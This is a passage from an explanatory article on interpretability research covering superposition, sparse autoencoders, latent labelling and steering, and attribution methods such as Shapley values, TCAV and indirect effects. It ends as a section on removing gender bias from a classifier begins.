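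| Input x | Activation h | Before the ReLU | Output x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (½, √3/2) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one property is present, the model recovers it exactly. When two are present, it outputs each at half its strength, and when all three are present, it returns the same output as for an empty input. A better decoder would not solve this, because some inputs produce identical activations. For example, (1, 1, ½) and (½, ½, 0) both give h = (¼, √3/4), so no later layer could distinguish them.

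The scheme works only when few properties are active at once. We compare it with two alternatives, again with b = 0. One stores two properties at right angles and drops the third. The other gives one property its own axis and places the remaining two in opposite directions on the other axis, so they cancel when both are present. The table gives the average squared error, summed over the three outputs, assuming the properties are independent and equally important and each is either 1 or 0.

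| Chance that each property is present | Drop one property | One opposite pair | Three at 120 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.600 | 0.720 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.400 | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.017 |

A different arrangement has the lowest error in each row. Elhage and colleagues saw the same order when they trained models. The models dropped properties when the inputs were dense, then used opposite pairs and later other shapes as the inputs became sparser.

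In the 120-degree arrangement, the first neuron has the values 1, −½ and −½ when the first, second and third properties are each present alone. The second neuron has the values 0, 0.87 and −0.87. A researcher looking at the second neuron would see it respond to two properties in opposite ways. Both neurons would seem to have mixed meanings, even though each property has its own direction.

The activation space of a layer with m neurons contains only m directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with m, and features stored along these directions interfere very little. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that a layer can hold exponentially many features relative to its neurons, even if the next layer must be able to read each one linearly.

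The number of learned features also depends on which properties occur together, whereas correlated columns in a table remain separate features. Elhage and colleagues found that when two properties were strongly correlated and the toy model had room for only one direction, it stored a combination of the two.

### Rotating the axes

The axes of the toy model's hidden layer have no meaning of their own. Let O be a matrix that rotates the two-dimensional plane, and replace W with OW. A rotation keeps lengths and angles the same, so OᵀO is the identity matrix, and

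(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW

The output depends on W only through WᵀW, so the rotated model gives the same output for every input. If the three directions are rotated by 90 degrees, for example, W₁ becomes (0, 1). The first neuron, which used to respond most strongly to the first property, no longer responds to it. If a researcher had labelled that neuron after the first property, the label would now be wrong, even though the model's behaviour has not changed.

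A data scientist could similarly replace a table's temperature and wind speed columns with two rotated mixtures of them and adjust the model's first-layer weights to compensate. The predictions would stay the same. But the temperature column has a meaning independent of any model because it records thermometer readings, while 0.6 × temperature + 0.8 × wind speed is a quantity that nobody set out to measure. No such measurement gives meaning to the axes of the toy model's hidden layer.

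The same reasoning applies approximately to a transformer's residual stream, the running representation that each layer adds to. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation there singles out the axes, so feature directions may point anywhere. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) states the general principle that a quantity that changes when someone rewrites the weights without changing the model's outputs is a property of how the weights are written, not of the model.

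The attention step compares two lists of numbers, called queries and keys, to decide which tokens draw information from which. Besides rotating both lists, one can stretch or skew the queries and make a compensating change to the keys, and in standard attention every comparison comes out the same. A researcher therefore can't learn anything about the model itself from even the angle between two directions in the space of queries.

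### Where neuron axes do have meaning

Neuron axes become meaningful where the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Suppose a layer computes (1, −1) and applies a ReLU, which gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the activation by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating it back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so rotating the axes here would change the model. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. The hidden layer of a transformer's feed-forward step has one. So do the layers of image networks such as InceptionV1, which helps explain the curve detectors.

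A privileged basis makes learned features more likely to line up with neurons, but does not guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model and trained it with ten properties and five neurons. When each property was present at least half the time, every neuron represented a single property. When properties were present only 5 to 8% of the time, all five neurons were polysemantic, and at intermediate frequencies the layer contained both kinds. They caution that this model did not need the extra ReLU and tended to work around it. However, the neurons of another model, which needed the ReLU to compute absolute values, also became polysemantic as properties became rarer.

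The language-model neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text is in a layer of this kind. Its axis is meaningful in that the computation treats it differently from other directions, but no single label covers everything the neuron responds to.

### Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition

Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among the other three tokens the rest of the time. Its average cross-entropy loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about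 0.69. Training would therefore favour the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition.

They arrived at this example after trying to train language models without superposition. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, many neurons remained polysemantic. Barez and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that polysemantic neurons can form even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own, and conclude that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks, but were much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes.

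A neuron with several meanings cannot be given a single heading like a column in a table, whether or not superposition is the cause. The cause matters more to researchers who search for directions, because superposition is the main reason to expect many more directions than neurons.

### Features that need more than one direction

The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form, in which networks represent every feature as a single direction, and a weak form, in which they represent some features that way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a version of the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate some human-interpretable features well enough to be useful.

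Some features, such as the days of the week, need more than one direction. Lee and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues, in a 2025 ICLR paper, found that the language models GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B arrange the days and the months in circles. A circle suits the days because Sunday comes just before Monday, whereas a line would put them at opposite ends. If the seven days are evenly spaced, moving forward by one day is always a turn of about 51 degrees. Suppose a researcher measures only how far each activation points towards Monday, with Monday itself scoring 1. Tuesday and Sunday are equally far from Monday on the circle, so both score 0.62 and the researcher cannot tell them apart. Locating every day by its angle requires a second direction.

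Yao and colleagues reply that linear need not mean one-dimensional. A learned feature may occupy a plane instead of a line, and reversible linear changes to the activation space map lines to lines and planes to planes. On this view, the circle refutes the claim that each feature has one direction, but not a broader linear hypothesis. That seems right, though the broader hypothesis is less helpful for reading off a value, because a researcher who knows the plane must still discover that the day depends on the angle within it.

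Other structures are curved in more complicated ways. Lee and colleagues list studies from 2025 that found spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition and for the elements of the periodic table. A spiral can record both a number's size and its place in a repeating cycle, such as that of last digits. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of GRUs, an older type of network, which stored the position of a token in concentric layers.

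Sometimes a feature that seems to be represented nonlinearly turns out to be linear when researchers describe it differently. In one study, a small GPT model learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, and linear probes told black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's, and accuracy rose to 99%. The model represents the board linearly in terms of whose turn it is, not in terms of color. Because it predicts moves for both sides in turn, the current player's pieces are black on one move and white on the next.

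This result supports the hypothesis, but it also shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute, since a defender can always say that a failed test used the wrong feature. The weak form is even harder to refute because it covers only some features, and a feature without a direction may not be one of them. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that researchers specify, for every claim, the model, the place in it, the feature, the data, and the allowed error. Researchers should also state whether the claim concerns what a linear probe can recover or what the model uses to produce its output.

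The evidence that models represent features linearly is mixed. A 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues, for example, found linear representations of relations whose members often appear together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not of rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. The main theoretical arguments for linear representations also apply only to a model's last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest ones in the middle layers, and this mismatch is unexplained.

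### Are learned features the units of computation?

A more basic objection is that directions may describe a network's activations well without being the parts it computes with. Barez and colleagues mention arguments that some features emerge from the workings of a network's circuits and are not explicit objects in it.

The bicycle example from earlier shows the difficulty. Suppose the activations of two neurons in a hidden layer are (0, 0) on a cold weekday, (1, 0) on a warm weekday, (0, 1) on a cold weekend day and (1, 1) on a warm weekend day. One researcher could describe the layer with two learned features, warmth and weekend, and another could use four, one for each kind of day. Both descriptions reproduce every activation exactly.

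Which description matches the computation depends on the next layer, so the activations alone can't determine it. If the next layer adds one amount for warmth and another for the weekend, the first description fits. If it contains a neuron that computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), which is active only on warm weekend days, at least one of the four cases has its own effect on the computation.

One reply is that a description can be useful without being the only correct one. If the network treats all warm weekend days alike, a researcher can test that case once instead of testing every such day. Another reply is based on universality, the appearance of similar features in separately trained models. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features, but thought their evidence of universality suggested that features exist beyond individual models. Some researchers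 have started to treat the transformations that the weights perform, rather than features in the activations, as the basic units.

The same disagreements arise whenever researchers try to list a real model's learned features. The toy model's directions were easy to inspect because its designers had chosen the properties. In a language model, researchers have to estimate the directions from activations, usually by fitting a dictionary with a sparse autoencoder. Two different dictionaries may both fit the same activations, as the four kinds of day show.

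## How does a sparse autoencoder find learned features, and how far can its list be trusted?

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of an already trained model. The SAE represents each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The limit to a few directions is essential because a layer of 512 neurons gives only 512 numbers per token, and countless combinations of directions from a dictionary of 4,096 add up to those numbers. Allowing only a few directions to be active at once rules out most of these combinations.

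### Training the dictionary

Researchers choose one place in the model, run a large body of text through it, and save the activation at that place for each token. For their 2023 study of a one-layer language model, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, used 8 billion activations from its 512 neurons. The SAE processes each activation h in two steps. An encoder computes a strength for every latent:

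fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

A decoder then multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

h′ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here eᵢ holds the encoder's weights for latent i, dᵢ is the latent's direction, and bᵢ and c are adjustable constants. A latent with a strength of zero is inactive. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the average of

‖h − h′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

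The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the active latents, and the researcher sets its weight, λ. The directions must have a fixed length because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with long directions.

The penalty also distorts the strengths. Suppose an activation equals a·d₁. The loss is then (a − f₁)² + λf₁, which is smallest when f₁ = a − λ/2, so the SAE understates the strength even when it has found the right direction. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe several designs that address this. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty and instead keeps the k largest strengths for each activation, setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the cap to a whole batch of activations, so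 some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero, and training adjusts the threshold separately for each latent.

Some latents stop activating during training, and researchers call them dead. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of dead latents to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

### Labelling and testing latents

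A trained SAE numbers its latents but does not label them. To label one, a researcher collects texts in which it is active and looks for what they have in common. A language model usually does this, because a dictionary can contain millions of latents. A language model also scores each label by using it to predict where the latent will be active in other texts. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) describes two inexpensive versions of this test. In detection, the language model picks out the texts that contain a token activating the latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a text are ones that activate the latent.

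These scores measure only how well a label predicts the latent's activity. To test whether the latent affects the model's output, researchers change its strength partway through the computation and let the later layers run as usual. Ablation sets the strength to zero, while steering raises or lowers it, often by fixing it at a chosen value.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, steered Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. When they fixed a latent labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" at ten times its maximum strength, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. When they fixed a latent for code errors at a high strength, the model reported an error in code that had none. At a large negative strength, the model predicted what faulty code would have produced without the fault.

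They consider this compelling evidence for the labels, because they chose the labels from texts that activate the latents, then intervened in texts where the latents were inactive. A latent that passes both kinds of test nearly meets Barez and colleagues' definition of a feature. However, no ordinary text activates a latent at ten times its maximum, so the experiment is weaker evidence that the model relies on that direction in normal use. Ablation at ordinary strengths tests this more directly, but it requires a separate model run for each latent.

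Latents seem to be better units than neurons. Templeton and colleagues randomly sampled latents from the smallest of their three dictionaries and found that 82% had no neuron in any earlier layer whose activity correlated with theirs at more than 0.3. They also found that automatic labels predicted the activity of 100 random latents significantly better than that of 100 random neurons.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

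The latents describe the reconstruction, h′, but the model computes with h, and no latent describes the difference between the two. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. The remaining variance, up to 35%, might come from learned features that the dictionary lacks, errors in the strengths of those it has, or structure that a sum of a few directions can't describe.

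The share of variance does not measure how much of the model's behaviour the latents explain. The training loss measures distances between activations, not their effect on later layers, so a small error in one direction may affect the model's predictions more than a large error in another. Researchers therefore also replace h with h′ and measure how much worse the predictions become. Leask and colleagues did this for eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small. On a scale where deleting the activations scores 0 and leaving them intact scores 1, a dictionary of 768 latents scored 0.915 and one of 98,304 scored 0.980. If 0 is instead the result of replacing the activations with the layer's average, which harms predictions less than deletion, the scores are 0.876 and 0.970.

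Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. The reconstruction may still contain information that has no latent of its own, because several latents can specify something together. In their example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City.

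### How many features does the model have?

Researchers choose the number of latents before training an SAE. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 in detail. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead latents | Live latents, approximately | Latents for San Francisco |
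|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

Each of these totals depends on the size of the dictionary and on how well the training went, so none of them is the number of features in Claude 3 Sonnet in the way that twelve is the number of columns in the bicycle table. Counting only the live latents does not help much, because their number also rises with dictionary size.

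There is also no obvious dictionary size at which to stop. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary was more likely to have a latent for a chemical element, city, animal or food if the training text mentioned it often. They estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

### Splitting, absorption and canonical units

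The San Francisco latents are an example of feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. If splitting were the only difference between the two, the small dictionary would cover the same features in less detail. Leask and colleagues tested whether any dictionary contains "canonical units", which would have to be unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down into smaller units).

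One test of completeness is to insert latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent that improves the reconstruction supplies information the smaller SAE missed, while one that worsens it duplicates something already there. Testing every combination would take too long, so the angle between directions served as a guide. In GPT-2 Small, latents tended to add information if their cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, meaning their directions were more than about 46 degrees apart. In a dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's reconstructions were noticeably worse on text containing that phrase.

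"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions of 49,152 existing latents instead of on activations. The meta-SAE described each direction as a sum of about four entries from a stock of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

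Leask and colleagues attribute such compound latents to the sparsity penalty. The two neurons in the earlier bicycle example show how. Suppose the four kinds of day are equally common. One dictionary has two latents, one for warmth and one for the weekend. Another has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/√2, 1/√2). Both reconstruct every activation exactly.

| Day | Activation | Strengths with two latents | Strengths with three latents |
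|---|---|---|---|
| Cold weekday | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Warm weekday | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cold weekend day | (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Warm weekend day | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 0, √2 |
| Average total strength | | 1 | 0.85 |

An encoder can produce the strengths in the last column by computing ReLU(h₁ − h₂), ReLU(h₂ − h₁) and ReLU(√2h₁ + √2h₂ − √2). The dictionary with a separate latent for warm weekend days has a lower total strength, so the L1 penalty favours it. This holds even if the next layer just adds one amount for warmth and another for the weekend, because SAE training doesn't involve the next layer. With a cap of one active latent, the two-latent dictionary couldn't reconstruct a warm weekend day.

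The first of the three latents is easy to mislabel. A researcher who saw only weekday examples might call it "warm day", although it is inactive on warm weekend days. A similar problem in language models is called absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) cites work by Chanin and colleagues in which a latent for words starting with L may be inactive on "lion" because a more specific latent for that word is active instead. Someone who used the general latent to find every word starting with L would miss some, whereas a table column that recorded each word's first letter would identify them all.

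Leask and colleagues' case that SAEs are incomplete seems stronger than their case that latents are not atomic. The meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance of the directions, and some of the parts it found are odd. One part of the latent for the Android operating system, for example, represents Californian cities. Successfully breaking down the Einstein latent also does not show that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from those parts. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, but they still consider SAEs useful and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

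### Training the same SAE twice

Training an SAE twice can test whether its dictionary is simply a list of what the model contains. If it is, the second run should produce the same list in a different order. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

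To compare the two dictionaries, the researchers paired each latent in the first with one in the second so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They did this separately for encoder weights and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%. The researchers also trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer, and on average about 35% of the latents in an SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

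Labels for shared latents scored higher on average, but some unshared latents also had high-scoring labels. One was active on definite articles and other common words in legal language, and its label scored 0.91 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Each run therefore missed some interpretable latents that another run found.

How much SAEs trained with different seeds agree depends on their design. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, and earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose note that those studies used smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty. In their own tests, SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Longer training increased the overlap,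 and larger dictionaries reduced it. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, rather than a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

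Gerasimov and colleagues then removed two kinds of latents from the reconstructions: stable ones, which reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and unstable ones, which reappeared in 5% or fewer. Removing stable latents did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions, even though they removed four times as many unstable ones. (The larger number roughly made up for unstable latents being active less often.) The unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for the stable latents.

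They argue that unstable latents are not just noise, because different runs may describe the same region of activation space with different directions. For example, one SAE might find three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and a second SAE might find the same arrangement turned by 60 degrees. Each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, so their cosine similarity is only 0.5. By the 0.7 standard, the two SAEs share no latents, although both describe the same plane. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from one run lay in much the same subspace as those from another.

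This is a good reply to the claim that SAEs find nothing reproducible, but it does not justify treating the individual latent as a unit. If only the plane is stable, a label attached to one direction within it describes something specific to one training run. The shared subspace also had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's, so the agreement is less specific than in the plane example. The difference between 75% and 42% may come partly from the smaller dictionaries and the different model. Gerasimov and colleagues' matching rule also ignored the encoder weights.

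A practical response is to keep the latents that recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized new SAEs with the most stable ones. After brief further training, the new SAEs explained almost as much variance as ordinary SAEs.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap and colleagues tested whether the usual measures of SAE quality can distinguish a trained model from one that has learned nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of each model with random weights. Some versions had entirely random parameters, and another kept the trained token embeddings. As a control, they ran the trained model but replaced the embedding with new random numbers each time a token occurred, so that repeats of the same token had different embeddings.

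A language model wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Several measures of reconstruction quality showed a similar pattern. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' finding that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

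A possible explanation for the control's result is that a transformer with random weights still receives the same embedding each time the word "coffee" occurs, so the resulting activations have something in common. An SAE can devote a latent to them, and the label "the word coffee" will predict that latent's activity very well. The label is accurate, but it describes a regularity in the input text rather than something the network learned in training.

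Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many distinct tokens activated each latent. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random models, they remained tied to one or a few tokens. The results show that a high average label score does not prove that the latents reflect something the model learned, but Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models. They mention a study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They recommend that researchers routinely include random models for comparison. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a more recent study, examines whether SAEs beat random baselines.

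### Coffee and coffins

Labels that are accurate on average can also be bad for individual latents. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce the main results of the Claude 3 Sonnet study with publicly available tools. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a collection of SAEs with 32,768 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. A language model had already written the labels.

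The basic results held up. A latent in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on words such as "coffee" and "espresso" and on coffee terms in German and Japanese. Its activation rose steadily across four groups of sentences of increasing relevance to coffee. When the researchers strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Weakening it removed coffee from a sentence about a Brazilian crop served at Swedish breakfasts.

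A latent in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, it normally continued with "coffin", but with the latent strongly suppressed it used words such as "casket". Similarly, a latent labelled as referring to Morocco responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals", and one for exposure to hazards was also active on text about a photographer adjusting a camera's exposure.

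In the coffin case, the latent consistently responded to "coff" and influenced whether the model produced "coff", so the label was wrong. This mistake can easily happen when most of the examples used to write the label are about coffee. To catch it, someone has to test the latent on words that share the spelling but not the meaning. Templeton and colleagues distinguish this problem of specificity, where a latent is active when the concept is absent, from sensitivity, which is how reliably the latent is active when the concept is present. They found sensitivity harder to measure. The layer 18 coffee latent was not fully sensitive, since it missed "portafilter" and "ristretto".

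Labels did not reliably indicate whether latents behaved alike or differed in a useful way. Layer 18 had five latents with labels about coffee. For each, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that its label should fit best, then compared the responses of all five latents. The intended latent scored highest in only two of the five groups. One latent, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison". *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that existing evaluations do not reveal such redundancy and mixed meanings among latents.

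The effect of steering depended heavily on its strength, which is set by a coefficient. With a tennis latent at a coefficient of 1, the model's stated favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it didn't become tennis until the coefficient was 2. With a latent about coffee and health, the model mentioned coffee at 5 and hot tea at 6, and its grammar had begun to break down by 8. Someone who tried only one coefficient could have drawn the wrong conclusion about either latent.

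Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so the study shows that these failures occur but not how often. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a safety concern, and that researchers should give more weight to what happens when they change a latent than to its description. The coffin example supports this second point, since the funeral sentence revealed an error that was not apparent from the label. The tennis example shows that researchers also need to check steering at several strengths and on several prompts.

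## What do attribution methods measure when they are run on a transformer?

An attribution method divides a model's output, or a change in it, among units that the researcher has chosen beforehand. In a table, the columns are such obvious units that people rarely notice they have made a choice. A transformer has several candidates, including input tokens, neurons in a layer, directions in activation space and dictionary latents. A researcher can apply much the same procedure to any of them, but the scores will measure different things.

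*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) calls an internal unit a mediator because it lies on the causal path from input to output. In its account, a researcher makes two decisions, first picking a type of mediator and then a method of searching for the ones that matter. Neurons and attention heads are parts of the network, so a researcher can test them one at a time. Finding a direction that mixes several neurons requires an extra tool, such as a classifier or a sparse autoencoder.

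### Scoring the tokens of a text

To compute Shapley scores for a text, a data scientist has to decide how to represent an absent token. In the SHAP library, a component called a masker specifies how to hide parts of the input, according to SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers*. SHAP's masker for text splits the text with a tokenizer and replaces each hidden token with a mask token. *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, a tutorial for a similar library called shapiq, scores the sentence "I really loved this amazing film". Each of the six words is a player, and a coalition is any subset of them. A coalition's value is the model's sentiment score when only those words are visible, adjusted so that the fully masked sentence has a value of zero. Six words make 64 coalitions. For long texts, software samples coalitions or groups neighbouring tokens.

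Suppose a model outputs 0 when both words of the text "not good" are masked, −1 for "not" alone, 3 for "good" alone and −2 for the full phrase. The Shapley formula gives "not" a score of −3 and "good" a score of 1. If the same model outputs 0 for "very" alone and 4 for "very good", then "good" scores 3.5 in that phrase, although it is the same word in the same position.

A column's score also varies from row to row, but a temperature column always holds temperatures, so a data scientist can average its scores over a year of bicycle rentals and call the result the importance of temperature. A token position has no fixed meaning, so we would learn very little from averaging the scores at the seventh position. Averaging by word works better, though "bank" may still mean a riverbank in one text and a lender in another.

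When researchers write every text to the same template, each position has a fixed meaning, like a column in a table. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) studied sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees", in which the second word is always the subject, and averaged effects separately at each position. For ordinary prose, they summed the effects over all positions in each text before averaging, which discards where in the text each effect occurred.

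The choice of replacement affects token scores just as the baseline affects column scores. Deleting a word moves the later words forward and may leave an ungrammatical sentence. A mask token keeps the other words in place, but most models that generate text were not trained with one, so the coalition values come from inputs unlike the training data. Replacing "loved" with "watched" gives a natural sentence, but the score for "loved" then measures only its effect relative to "watched".

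### Testing a direction that a person has chosen

Image classifiers have a similar problem, because the same pixel shows different things in different pictures. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by moving attribution from the input to a direction inside the network. Its method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), measures how sensitive a prediction (such as "zebra") is to a concept that the user supplies (such as stripes).

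The user collects pictures that show the concept (30 were enough in some experiments) and a set of random pictures, and runs both through the network. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them. For each picture of a zebra, the researcher computes

S = ∇h · v

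where h is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the layer's activation and ∇h is its gradient. S is the rate at which the score changes as the activation moves along v. In a layer with two neurons, a gradient of (2, −1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small push towards stripes would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 pictures out of 100, the score is 0.8. The size of S plays no part, so a very slight sensitivity in most pictures can produce a high score.

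A linear classifier will return some direction even if the "concept" pictures are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In two widely used image networks, the method confirmed that red matters for predicting "fire engine" and stripes for predicting "zebra", though the networks had not been trained to predict "red" or "striped". The three pictures of stripes most similar to a direction for "CEO" showed pinstripes.

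TCAV needs only activations and gradients, so it can also be used on a transformer. Its direction resembles a table column in that a person names it before the test and its definition is the same for every input. But that definition is only a set of example pictures. If most of the example pictures for "striped" show fabric, the direction may partly stand for fabric, and the user cannot tell this from the score. The user must also think of the concept first. Marks and colleagues object that such methods are poorly suited to cases where researchers cannot anticipate how a model produces a surprising behaviour.

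### Estimating the effect of every latent

With latents as the units, researchers can measure effects first and look for names afterwards. Marks and colleagues work with pairs of texts, for example "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a number m computed from the model's output, here the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". For a latent whose strength is a in the first text and a′ in the second, the indirect effect is

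IE = m(first text, with the latent set to a′) − m(first text)

A large positive value means that the latent does much to move the model towards "are". An exact calculation needs a separate run of the model for each latent. The researchers therefore estimate it from a gradient:

IE ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a′ − a)

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes gradients, are enough to estimate the effects of all the latents at once.

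The estimate assumes that m changes linearly between a and a′. Suppose the later layers turn a latent's strength into ReLU(a − 1), with a = 0 and a′ = 3. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is also 0. Averaging the gradient over ten evenly spaced strengths from 0.3 to 3 gives 0.7, because seven of them exceed 1, and the estimate becomes 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. This averaging applies the idea behind Integrated Gradients to latents instead of inputs. Marks and colleagues found the single-gradient estimate accurate in most of the network but too low in parts of its earliest layers, so they used the average over ten points.

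Marks and colleagues keep the latents with the largest effects and estimate the connections between them to obtain a circuit. They also include the SAE's reconstruction errors as units, so that the calculation covers what the latents miss. In Pythia-70M, a circuit of 100 units accounted for most of the model's ability to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. For Gemma-2-2B, the numbers were 500 and 50,000. Marks and colleagues warn that the comparison is unfair to neurons, because an error unit is a vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits of neurons can also be small, so neurons may be better units than these figures suggest.

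### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues then tried to repair a biased classifier. They trained it on a language model's activations from short professional biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the correct answer as well as profession did. They tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

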